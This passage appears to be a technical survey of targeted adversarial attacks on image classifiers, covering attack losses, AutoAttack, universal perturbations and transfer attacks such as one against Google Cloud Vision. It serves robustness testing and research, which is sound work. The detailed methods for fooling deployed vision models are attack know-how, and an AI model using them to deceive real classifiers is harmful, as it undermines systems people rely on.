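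The starting confidence does matter if the loss uses pₜ itself instead of its logarithm. As the target's logit rises, pₜ changes at a rate of pₜ(1 − pₜ), which is almost zero when the model considers the target very unlikely. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on 1,000 MNIST examples, using three methods of keeping the pixel values valid. The table shows the success rates for four of these losses, given as a range where the results differed between methods.

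| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest other confidence minus target's confidence | 80–83% | 44–74% | 18–53% |
| Shortfall of target's confidence from 0.5 | 86–100% | 55–71% | 24–35% |
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Highest other logit minus target's logit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every target was reachable, but a tester using only the first loss in the table would have missed about half to four-fifths of the hardest ones.

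The gradient's size mattered in this experiment because the attack minimised the perturbation's length plus a constant times the loss. If the loss has a tiny gradient near the original image, the length term keeps the image where it is. A constant large enough to overcome this becomes far too large once the gradient grows. Carlini and Wagner explain the same way why the cross-entropy needed perturbations 18% to 34% longer than the logit difference. Their explanation doesn't fit the formula above, which gives the targeted cross-entropy its largest gradient at the start, so the extra length probably has another cause.

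*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes an untargeted loss equal to the highest wrong confidence minus the correct one. It reports that an attack using this loss beat other individual attacks on 29 robustly trained networks, which seems to contradict the earlier poor results for confidence differences. However, the attack takes sign steps, which ignore the gradient's size, and robustly trained networks usually have less extreme confidences. The main tests also counted any wrong label as a success, so they are weak evidence for using this loss to reach one unlikely class.

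### When the logits are too small

Very small logits cause the opposite failure. With C classes, the confidence in each class approaches 1/C, and the direction of a targeted attack becomes wₜ − w̄, where w̄ is the average of all weight vectors. An untargeted attack moves along w̄ − wₛ. Neither direction depends on which classes have the highest logits for the image. Wu and colleagues point out that because the direction in feature space stays fixed, an attack with many steps behaves much like one with a single step.

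The averaged direction still makes some progress. If ten classes have weight vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, a step along wₜ − w̄ closes the gap between source and target about 75% as fast as an equally long step along wₜ − wₛ. The attack may therefore use up its budget before reaching a class that a better direction would have reached.

Wu and colleagues measured both failures on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50. They divided all the weights in an adversarially trained network's last layer by the same number, which doesn't change the predicted labels. Accuracy under AutoAttack stayed the same whatever the number, but accuracy under PGD was lowest near the original scale and rose when they made the logits much larger or smaller. With very large logits, the share of zero entries in the gradient levelled off near the network's clean accuracy,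 because the gradient vanishes only for images the network labels correctly.

They also tested rescaling methods that developers use to help tail classes. After training, these methods divide each class's last-layer weights by a different number, so they change some labels. The attacks used a budget of 8/255, and PGD took 20 steps.

| Change to the last layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
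|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.33% | 29.30% | 28.15% |
| Divide by a power of the class's number of examples | 73.84% | 39.05% | 28.23% |
| Divide by a power of the weight vector's length | 72.70% | 36.57% | 29.77% |

Dividing each class's weight vector by a power of its number of examples appeared to add almost 10 points of robustness under PGD, but the gain was only 0.08 points under AutoAttack. Every class has more than one example, so this shrinks all the weight vectors, which suggests that PGD was following an averaged direction. The attacks were untargeted, so the experiment doesn't show whether rescaling made the tail classes easier to reach.

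### Losses based on logit differences

Carlini and Wagner chose to minimise

max(maxⱼ≠ₜ zⱼ − zₜ, −κ)

The inner difference is the logit margin with its sign reversed, so it is negative exactly when the model predicts the target. The constant κ ≥ 0 sets how far the target's logit must exceed the others before the loss stops falling. Until then, the attack pushes the features along wₜ − wᵣ, where r is the other class with the highest logit, and this push does not weaken as the model becomes more confident in the source or the target.

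Xie and colleagues point out that adding the cross-entropy objectives of the targeted and untargeted attacks gives ln pₜ − ln pₛ, which equals zₜ − zₛ. The two factors in each column of the first table therefore add up to 1, so one is large where the other is small.

The Carlini-Wagner loss still depends on the scale of the logits, since doubling them doubles its gradient. This does not affect attacks that use only the signs of the gradient, but it matters when the objective also penalizes the length of the perturbation, so Carlini and Wagner search for a suitable weight between the two terms for each image. The loss also includes only the rival class with the highest logit at each step, so the attack may alternate between two rivals.

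Croce and Hein remove the dependence on scale by dividing by another difference between logits. In the form that an attacker minimises, their targeted difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

(zₛ − zₜ) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

where z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th highest logit. Adding a constant to all logits cancels within each difference, and multiplying them by a positive number cancels in the fraction. The denominator averages the third and fourth logits because using the third alone would cause a failure. If the source were first and the target third, the numerator and denominator would be equal, and the loss would be 1 with no gradient.

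The DLR loss can mislead someone testing one particular class, because its numerator compares the target only with the source. Suppose a perturbed image has logits of 6 for a third class, 3 for the target, 2 for the source and 0 for a fourth class. The DLR loss is (2 − 3)/(6 − 1) = −0.2, which is negative as if the attack had succeeded, although the model predicts the third class. The Carlini-Wagner difference is 6 − 3 = 3, which is positive because the target is still behind. AutoAttack would count this image as a success because it accepts any wrong label. A tester who wants the target must check the final label, and could replace zₛ in the numerator with the highest logit other than the target's.

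The DLR loss was more dependable than the cross-entropy when Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks. They compared each network's accuracy under an attack using each loss with its accuracy under the strongest attack. The largest difference was 89 points for the cross-entropy but less than 12 for the targeted DLR loss. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.5% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the strongest attack.

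An attack can also keep the cross-entropy and rescale the logits at every step. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, study a method that divides the logits by the current gap between the two highest, so that the gap is always 1. They replace the 1 with a value that minimises the worst-case rounding error, and report stronger attacks than with the cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner or DLR losses. For an untargeted attack with two classes, their criterion gives a gap of about 1.28, where the gradient is only 4% larger than at 1. Rounding error is already negligible at that scale, so any further improvement probably comes from the different weights the new scale gives to the wrong classes.

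### Steps, restarts and targets

An attack with a good loss still fails if its search is too short. In the same 2016 work, Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet network, and counted an attack as successful no matter how large a change it needed. But the three attacks below limit how much any pixel value can change.

| Attack | Any wrong class | Random target | Hardest setting, labelled "least likely" |
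|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the hardest setting, the one-step attack never reached the target at any of the many step sizes tried. The paper's own attack reached it every time, with an average change of 0.01, or 1% of the brightness range. A one-step attack therefore gives almost no information about whether a model can be made to predict an unlikely class.

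Adding steps helps only while the attack is still improving. With a fixed step size, Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levelled off after a few steps. Their version of PGD, APGD, adjusts the step size as follows:

1. Start with a step twice as large as the budget, projecting back as usual.
2. At set points in the run, check how many recent steps improved the loss.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters did, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size.
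4. After halving, continue from the best point so far.

The choice of loss mattered more than adjusting the step size. With the cross-entropy loss, the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy across 43 networks to 54.8%. APGD reduced it to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with the untargeted DLR loss.

Restarts help an attack escape local optima, and trying several targets has a similar effect when any wrong label counts as success. Croce and Hein compared five random restarts of the untargeted DLR attack with one targeted run against each of nine classes. The targeted runs were stronger on 35 of 36 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and left one network with 35.9% accuracy, compared with 48.4% under the untargeted attack. Part of this advantage may come from using 900 steps instead of 500. When the target is a single rare class, it makes more sense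 to use the extra steps for restarts and other losses aimed at that class.

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four attacks because they have different weaknesses. Untargeted APGD uses the cross-entropy loss, and targeted APGD uses the DLR loss. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary, and Square Attack searches at random without gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one of the 49 networks, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them.

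AutoAttack is still a common choice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 validation images at several L∞ budgets, citing its fixed settings, its mix of attacks and its automatic convergence checks. But AutoAttack's standard score is a poor measure of whether an attack can reach a rare class, because that class may not be among its nine targets and because it stops on an image once it finds any wrong label. A tester has to aim the targeted attacks at the chosen class and count only that label as a success.

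### Telling a distant class from a stalled attack

Four checks help show whether an attack failed because the class is too far away or because the search stalled.

The easiest check is to multiply and divide all the logits by 10 and by 100, repeating the attack each time. Rescaling doesn't change the decision regions, so if the success rate changes by clearly more than it varies between random starts, the attack is the cause. This check can expose problems with cross-entropy, but the DLR loss will normally pass because scale cancels out of it. Passing therefore doesn't show that the DLR attack found everything reachable within the perturbation budget.

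Another check is to repeat the attack with larger budgets. Every perturbation allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one, so the true share of images that can reach the target never falls as the budget grows. For a distant class, success rises only at larger budgets, but it should still reach 100% once the budget is large enough to replace any input with an image from the target's region. If success levels off below 100%, or falls as the budget grows, the attack is missing perturbations that work.

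Different losses should also give similar results. A tester can run the targeted cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner and DLR losses on the same images and count an image as reachable if any of them succeeds. If all three fail, that is weaker evidence that the image is unreachable, because they all use gradients from the same network. Croce and Hein describe a network whose output jumps as the input changes. Its accuracy was 79.3% under FAB, 40.0% under APGD with the cross-entropy and 32.3% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 20.4%, and a longer run on 500 images lowered it to 8.0%. The tests should therefore include at least one attack that works without gradients.

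The last check is to record the gradient's norm, the share of its entries that are exactly zero and the logit margin at every step. While the target is still behind, these records can point to the cause:

| Gradient | Logit margin | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly zeros | Hardly changes | Rounding, or a network that blocks gradients |
| Normal size, with nearly equal confidences for all classes | Rises slowly | Averaged direction |
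| Normal size | Moves up and down | Steps too large, or rivals taking turns in the lead |
| Normal size | Rises steadily, then stops at the edge of the budget | Target probably beyond the budget |

If the cross-entropy gradient shrinks only after the target class has the highest score, it is behaving normally. If the margin stopped improving when the perturbation reached the edge of the budget, a slightly larger budget should let the same attack reach the target.

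## One perturbation for many images

An attacker computes a universal perturbation once and adds it to every image, instead of running PGD separately on each. The perturbed images then tend to fall into even fewer classes, and a target that per-image attacks reach easily may seem unreachable. Any universal perturbation that moves an image into the target class also works as a per-image perturbation for that image, so at the same budget the best universal attack can never reach a class from more images than the best per-image attack. A universal attack's failure is therefore weak evidence that the class is far away.

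### The 2016 algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, gave the first algorithm for finding such a perturbation:

1. Collect a set of images and start with a perturbation v of zero.
2. Take the next image x. If x + v already has a different label from x, skip it.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest further step that changes the label of x + v. The researchers used DeepFool for this.
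4. Add the step to v. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that doesn't.
5. Go through the images again until v changes the labels of a large enough share of them.

With 10,000 ImageNet training images and an L∞ limit of 10 brightness levels out of 255, the algorithm found perturbations that changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 other images, depending on the network. A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of the labels on GoogLeNet.

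### Why the steps favour a few classes

Every step in the algorithm is untargeted, yet the total can point strongly towards one class. In a linear model, the smallest step from source class s to the nearest wrong class t points along wₜ − wₛ. Suppose the attack takes one such step for each image, always with the same multiplier c. The steps add up to

c Σₖ (inₖ − outₖ) wₖ

where inₖ is the number of images whose step leads into class k, and outₖ is the number that start in class k.

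A class benefits from being the nearest wrong class for many others. In an example with five classes and one image each, the nearest wrong class is H for the images from A, B, C and D, and A for the image from H. The difference inₖ − outₖ is then 3 for H, 0 for A and −1 for each of B, C and D. If the weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles, the sum of the five steps raises the logit of H on every image and lowers those of B, C and D. If A and B were instead each other's nearest class, and C and D likewise, their four steps would cancel out.

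In this sum, the steps leading out of a tail class usually outweigh the steps leading into it. Unequal training data move the tail class's boundaries away from the head classes, so few steps lead into it, while its own images still contribute steps that lead out. The shared perturbation may then lower the tail class's logit on every image.

The algorithm also reinforces its early choices, because it computes each step from x + v instead of x. Suppose all weight vectors have length 1 and the first image, from A, has an A logit 1 above its H logit. The step that closes this gap raises the H logit of every later image by 0.5. Suppose a later image, from B, has a B logit 0.9 above its C logit and 1.0 above its H logit. Its smallest step from x would lead to C, but adding v reduces the gap to H to 0.5, so its smallest step now leads to H.

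The resulting perturbation depends on the order of the images because early steps matter. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images five times and got five perturbations that looked alike but pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine of at most 0.1 between any two.

### How strongly labels concentrate

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph of GoogLeNet's labels, with an arrow from class i to class j if the perturbation made the network classify most images of class i as j. The graph split into separate groups, and within each group most arrows pointed to a single label, which they called dominant. One perturbation can have several dominant labels, perhaps partly because images that already have one of them must get a different label to count as changed.

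Later attacks produced very strong concentration. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022), short for feature-gathering universal adversarial perturbation, attacks the features that enter a network's last layer. Its loss is the cosine similarity between an image's features before and after the perturbation, so minimizing it pushes the features away from their original direction without specifying a new one. The table shows results on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 10/255. DeiT is a family of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The other networks are convolutional, applying small filters across the whole image.

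| Network | Images whose label changed | Share of the most frequent label | Share of the top five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.8% | 35.2% | 60.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.5% | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| VGG16 | 98.5% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| VGG19 | 97.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| ResNet50 | 96.2% | 51.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet152 | 95.6% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.5% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| DeiT-S | 83.5% | 63.8% | 74.1% |
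| DeiT-B | 85.6% | 79.3% | 81.1% |

On VGG16, the most common label had a 93.3% share, which limits the effective number of classes to about 2 out of 1,000. AlexNet's images were just as easy to push out of their classes but spread over many more labels, so an effective universal perturbation doesn't have to produce one dominant label.

Dominant labels also distort measurements of how hard it is to push images out of a class. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) added one universal perturbation to all CIFAR-10 test images. The network's overall accuracy fell from 94.9% to 20.9%, but its accuracy on birds did not fall. If the perturbation pushes images towards "bird", bird images keep their correct label even if the network is not robust on them. They then computed a separate perturbation for the images of each class, and accuracy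 on every class, including birds, fell to about 10% or lower.

The radio classifier described earlier also tended to assign perturbed signals to a few classes, even though the attacker chose a target. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) built universal perturbations much as the 2016 algorithm does, by adding up steps for individual signals and limiting the total. They targeted each of the 24 classes in turn, but the attacks still pushed signals mainly into AM-DSB-SC, a form of amplitude modulation, and to a lesser extent into 128 QAM. Using a different perturbation for each source class did not remove this pattern.

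PGD could reach classes such as 16 PSK, so distance alone can't explain why the universal attack failed on them. Either no single perturbation works on enough signals, or adding up steps is a poor way to find one.

### Large regions or strong features

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesised that dominant labels occupy large regions of the input space, which would make them easy to reach from most images. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) proposed a different explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. As Benz and colleagues summarise it, the perturbation itself contains the features of some class, and the image behaves like noise added to it.

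The size of a region is fixed once a network is trained, so the first account predicts that different attacks on one network should find the same dominant label. Comparing the attack in *Dominant Patterns* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2021) with the later FG-UAP attack can test this prediction, because both used networks from the same public collection and the same budget.

| Network | *Dominant Patterns*, computed on ImageNet | *Dominant Patterns*, computed on COCO | *FG-UAP* |
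|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | sock | church | brain coral |
| VGG19 | common iguana | common iguana | brain coral |
| ResNet152 | theatre curtain | theatre curtain | theatre curtain |

Repeating the 2021 attack with the same images gave the same label, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the differences in labels. For each of three classes, a perturbation could make VGG16 assign more than 84% of all images to that class. This is evidence against the idea that one exceptionally large region determines the outcome, though a network could have several large regions.

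A small universal perturbation also needs the right direction. On CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, a universal perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed 85% of labels, while random perturbations of the same length changed only 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that changed the label of each of many images, and found that most of these perturbations lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. A random direction within a 100-dimensional subspace changed nearly 38% of the labels of images they had not used to find the subspace. The similar orientation of some parts of the boundaries near different images helps explain why one perturbation can work for many images, but it is compatible with either account of which label the perturbed images receive.

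If the feature account is right, the network should assign the dominant label to the perturbation even without any image. *FG-UAP* found this on all nine networks. The result is informative because the attack's loss never uses the features of the perturbation alone. *Dominant Patterns* reports that as a perturbed image passes through the layers of VGG19, its features come to resemble those of the perturbation more than those of the original image. But that attack's loss rewards similar outputs for the perturbation and the perturbed image, so the finding shows only that the perturbation's features can dominate the image's.

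The match might also occur regardless of the perturbation's features. A faint perturbation without an image is an almost featureless picture, and the network might give any such picture a label that has a very large region. A tester can check this by giving the network a blank picture. If the blank picture also gets the dominant label, the match is weak evidence about the perturbation's features.

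Another test is to shift the perturbation sideways. A convolutional network tends to recognise a pattern wherever it appears, but a perturbation that relies on exact pixel positions should stop working once it is moved. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) made targeted perturbations for a ten-class version of ImageNet. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect after shifts of various sizes, while the success rate of per-image ones fell to 10%, the level of chance, after a shift of more than eight pixels. When small patches of the universal perturbations were tested separately, those with the highest success rates looked most like the target class.

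These experiments favour the feature account of how a universal perturbation works. They are weaker evidence about why an untargeted attack turns predictions into brain coral rather than another class, because Park and colleagues chose their targets. Region size could still affect which class an untargeted attack produces. It may explain why one network kept its accuracy on birds, since *What do CNN neurons learn* found that another ten-class network labelled almost all random noise "bird". A direct test would estimate each class's share of random images on one network, then run many universal attacks on it with different losses and training images. If the attacks consistently push images into the classes with the largest shares, region size matters.

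### Asking for a particular class

A targeted universal attack looks for one perturbation δ that minimises the average loss for target t over many images:

minimise E[L(x + δ, t)] over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here E is the average over images x, and L is usually the cross-entropy. The attacker can solve this with PGD, averaging the gradient over a batch of images at each step. This method searches directly for a perturbation that produces the chosen class, instead of adding up steps to the nearest boundary.

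*FG-UAP* tested ten ordinary targets on VGG16, along with brain coral, the class that dominated its untargeted attack. It compared its own method with the one by Zhang and colleagues. The table shows four of the ordinary targets and brain coral. (The published loss adds the target's logit to a quantity that the attack minimises, which would push images away from the target, so the code presumably subtracts it.)

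| Target | Zhang and colleagues: label changed | Zhang and colleagues: target reached | FG-UAP: label changed | FG-UAP: target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 600 | 92.4% | 24.3% | 93.9% | 77.4% |
| Class 200 | 90.4% | 48.0% | 94.9% | 76.3% |
| Class 400 | 88.8% | 66.2% | 94.7% | 72.7% |
| Class 800 | 93.0% | 81.1% | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Brain coral | 97.7% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 93.7% |

The newer method more than tripled the success rate for class 600 on the same network. The older method had made that class seem hard to reach because its perturbation changed almost every label but sent three-quarters of the images to classes other than the target. Brain coral's success rate was still about ten points higher than that of the best ordinary target, so a dominant label is easier to reach, but an attacker can also move most of the images to another class by targeting it.

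Networks learn less from perturbations shared among many images than from perturbations computed for each image. Park and colleagues gave training images random new labels and added a perturbation aimed at each new label, so that only the perturbations linked images to labels. A network trained with per-image perturbations then classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for one trained with universal perturbations. Accuracy was 34.3% when the researchers computed each perturbation from 16 images and 19.1% when they used 256. A perturbation that must work on many images seems to use fewer of the features that distinguish the target, which could put some classes at a disadvantage.

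### Bicycle and road

The attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* minimises the same kind of objective without access to the network under attack or its training data. The attacker needs the network's class names, a set of unrelated labelled images and CLIP.

1. Add the perturbation to an unrelated image, then randomly rotate, shift and partly mask the result.
2. Measure how CLIP's features for the image have changed.
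3. For each class name, take CLIP's features for that name and subtract its features for the image's own label.
4. Use the cosine similarity between the change in step 2 and each difference in step 3 as a logit, and lower the cross-entropy for the target.

After 5,000 updates, the attacker can add the finished perturbation to any image. The default L∞ budget is 32/255, four times the 8/255 common in robustness tests. The table gives the success rates for five CIFAR-100 targets.

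| Target | ResNet | Range over five convolutional families | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 95.3% | 85.0–95.6% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Tiger | 87.0% | 80.5–91.5% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Motorcycle | 82.4% | 80.5–88.7% | 90.2% | 92.5% |
| Cup | 65.3% | 63.7–79.9% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| Road | 14.6% | 14.6–26.5% | 93.1% | 87.1% |

CIFAR-100 is balanced, so class frequency there can't explain the gap between bicycle and road on ResNet. Frequency in CLIP's training data probably doesn't explain it either. If that data had contained too few roads for CLIP to learn the class, the road perturbation should have failed on every network, but it succeeded on both vision transformer families, ViT and Swin.

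The paper's explanation, which it doesn't test, is that some classes depend on colour or on low-frequency features, meaning gradual changes across large areas. This is plausible for a universal perturbation, which adds the same pattern to every image. The pattern can draw the outline of a wheel on many backgrounds, but it can't give a surface a particular colour, because the result depends on the colour already there. Each pixel can also change by at most 12.5% of the brightness range, which is too little to make grass look like asphalt.

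The results on transformers show that this explanation is incomplete. If colour is the obstacle, it must affect only how convolutional networks recognise roads. The surrogate may also be responsible. The version of CLIP in these tests processes images with a vision transformer, so its perturbations may contain road features that other transformers use but convolutional networks don't. If a universal perturbation computed directly on the ResNet reached "road" at the same budget, the surrogate would be the cause. Testing both kinds of network on road photographs without colour would show whether the ResNet depends on colour more than the transformers do.

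The labrador retriever was the hardest of five targets on ImageNet, with an average success rate of 23.0%, compared with 64.4% to 69.7% for the others. The paper gives the same explanation for this class, but the presence of similar classes may matter more. The labrador was among the five highest-scoring classes for 63.4% of images, so the perturbation often raised its score without making it the top class. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and features common to dogs would raise many of their logits together.

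The paper's tests show that rival classes can matter a lot. When the researchers removed the other class names from the loss and only pulled images towards the target, success against ResNets fell from 95.3% to 71.3% for "bicycle" on CIFAR-100, and from 77.6% to 20.4% for "hen" on ImageNet.

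## Reaching a chosen class on a model the attacker cannot inspect

A transfer attack, such as the CLIP-based one, can miss a chosen class on the real model even when that class is close to the input, because a perturbation that works on the surrogate may not transfer. Since 2020, researchers have roughly tripled the success rate of targeted transfer attacks between one much-studied pair of networks, mainly by changing the loss and taking more steps.

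### Why reaching a class transfers worse than leaving one

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, with 100 images they had perturbed using four other networks. Their best attack removed the true label for 51% of the images but added the target label for only 18%. The service returns up to ten labels, and the target could appear anywhere in that list, whereas the true label had to be absent from it. Counting only the top label would probably have widened the gap between the two rates.

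As a simplified example, suppose two models give an image the same logits. An attack on the surrogate lowers the source class's logit by 7 and raises the target class's by 7, but only part of each change carries over to the other model.

| | Source | Neighbouring class | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, original image | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Surrogate, after the attack | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Other model, if 70% carries over | 7.1 | 8 | 6.9 |
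| Other model, if 50% carries over | 8.5 | 8 | 5.5 |

The target wins by 1 on the surrogate. At 70%, the neighbouring class wins on the other model, so the attack succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one. At 50%, the original label wins again. A stronger perturbation of the same kind would reach the target once the target's lead on the surrogate exceeded 2.6 at 70%, or 6 at 50%. Transfer attacks therefore aim for a large logit margin on the surrogate instead of stopping as soon as the target wins.

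In *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues report a case in which the original label returns on a second network. They perturbed a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, so that ResNet-50 would classify it as a church. ResNet-50's confidence in "bulbul" fell from 0.96 to zero, but Inception-v3's confidence in that label was still 0.87.

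The number of possible outputs may also matter. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) proposes that attacks transfer less well when they require a more exact output. For example, an attacker who wants a speech recogniser to produce a particular five-word sequence is targeting one of about 10²⁶ possible sequences.

Success rates also depend on which examples researchers count. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define the rate over the examples that already fool the surrogate, and *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) does the same for targeted attacks. If an attack reaches the target for 50 of 100 images on the surrogate and for 10 of those 50 on the other model, this rate is 20%, although the attacker succeeded on only 10% of the images. Gu and colleagues also describe a measure that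 records the target's rank after the attack, which can show progress towards a class even if the attack never reaches it.

### The Poincaré distance and the plain logit

The gradient of the targeted cross-entropy shrinks just when a transfer attack needs to raise the target class's score further above the others. This would not matter if each step used only the sign of the current gradient, but most transfer attacks also use momentum, which adds earlier gradients to the current one. The earlier gradients are larger, so they outweigh it. Li, Deng and colleagues found in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* that successive perturbations became almost identical late in the attack, and called this noise curing.

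They replaced the cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance, which grows without limit towards the surface of a ball of radius 1:

d(u, v) = arccosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

The vector u is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values. The vector v has a value just below 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class, so it lies very close to the surface. As u approaches v, the gradient grows instead of shrinking.

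Li and colleagues added a triplet term to push the image away from its source class. If the source and target logits are positive, it equals

max(0, (zₛ − zₜ)/‖z‖ + 0.007)

where ‖z‖ is the length of the whole logit vector. The term becomes zero once the target leads the source by 0.7% of that length. It can help remove the original label, but it hardly increases the margin after that.

The researchers built perturbations on five ImageNet networks and tested them on a sixth, rotating through all six. Each attack took 20 steps with an L∞ budget of 16/255. With an attack that randomly resizes the image at each step, average targeted success rose from 29.1% to 35.9% with the Poincaré distance, and to 38.0% when the triplet term was added. The Poincaré distance alone also left more images with their original label, and adding the triplet term corrected this.

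In the same experiment, the cross-entropy attack missed the target for 19% of images even on the networks used to build the perturbations. Twenty steps were evidently too few. Zhao and colleagues ran attacks for up to 300 steps and showed how much the number of steps mattered. They also proposed a simpler loss, −zₜ, which is the target's logit with its sign reversed. Its gradient with respect to that logit is always −1, so it never shrinks. The table gives targeted success rates for perturbations built on ResNet-50 and tested on another network, DenseNet-121.

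| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Poincaré distance with triplet term | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Plain logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

After 20 steps, the losses look almost equal. Earlier studies of targeted transfer typically stopped there, following the practice for untargeted attacks, which converge much faster. Stopping early could even reverse the ranking of the losses. In a test with six similar networks, the Poincaré loss had a higher success rate than cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% versus 51.6%) but a lower one after 100 (84.4% versus 87.7%).

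Zhao and colleagues also found that the Carlini-Wagner loss, a dependable choice for direct attacks, transferred consistently worse than the plain logit loss. This may be because, with a small κ, the Carlini-Wagner loss stops falling soon after the target class's logit becomes the largest.

### Calibrating the logits

The plain logit loss raises the target's score without regard to its rivals. Weng and colleagues observed in 2023 that it kept increasing the target's lead but also raised the logits of other classes. Under the cross-entropy, the lead stopped growing at a value such as 10. They kept the cross-entropy and divided all the logits by a constant T:

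L = −ln(exp(zₜ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T))

With two classes and a lead of 10, the factor 1 − pₜ that scales the gradient is 0.00005 at T = 1 but 0.12 at T = 5. The lead has to reach 50 before the gradient becomes as weak as before. After 300 steps from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the results were:

| T | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | Plain logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success | 19.5% | 42.7% | 67.7% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

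At a very large T, the attack follows the same averaged direction that hampers direct attacks when the logits are too small. The plain logit loss pushes in almost the same direction, because the classes' weight vectors nearly cancel when added together. In a transfer attack, this direction works far better than that of ordinary cross-entropy, and T = 5 works slightly better still, probably because it gives more weight to the strongest competing classes.

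The best T depends on the surrogate. Attacks transferred from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 succeeded 7.8% of the time at T = 5 and 13.8% at T = 20. To avoid choosing T, Weng and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by the gap between the two highest. Once the target has the highest logit, its confidence then stays below 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, so the gradient can't vanish. A third version maximises the cosine between the image's features and the target's weight vector. It worked well on ResNet-50 but almost never transferred from VGG-16. Combining it with T = 5 raised the success rate to 82.4% for transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

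In *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration and Truncated Feature Mixing*, Weng, Luo and Li (2024) attribute the differences between surrogates partly to the spread of each network's logits. Their later method divides the logits by (z₍₁₎ − μ)/(σT), where z₍₁₎ is the highest logit and μ and σ are the logits' mean and standard deviation.

Calibration also improves attacks that train a separate network, called a generator, to produce perturbations for one target. In the 2023 tests, training these generators with T = 5 raised average success over ten targets from 76.0% to 90.2% on four unseen networks.

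### Labels that keep high confidence on both models

A larger lead for the chosen class helps against every rival class, but a few rivals are the main obstacles. Zeng and colleagues ranked the labels by ResNet-50's confidence and compared ranks 2 to 500 with ranks 501 to 1,000, leaving out the original label. The labels ranked 2 to 500 also had higher average confidence on three other networks, for both clean and perturbed images.

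Two models may therefore favour some of the same wrong classes. Some of this agreement must come from the images themselves, since a jay looks somewhat like other birds and any good network's outputs will reflect that. But a class that both models favour on most inputs would also make most target classes harder to reach.

Their attack takes 200 steps and works against both the original label and the strongest other labels:

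1. For the first 150 steps, minimise −(zₜ − 0.2zₛ), which raises the target's logit and lowers the source's.
2. Find the ten labels with the highest confidence on the resulting image.
3. For the last 50 steps, also lower those labels' logits, but use only the part of their gradient at right angles to the gradient from step 1.

The restriction in step 3 protects the target class's features. If the target is "bulbul", the strongest rivals may include other birds, such as jays and jacamars, and lowering their logits without restriction would remove features that the classifier needs to recognize a bulbul.

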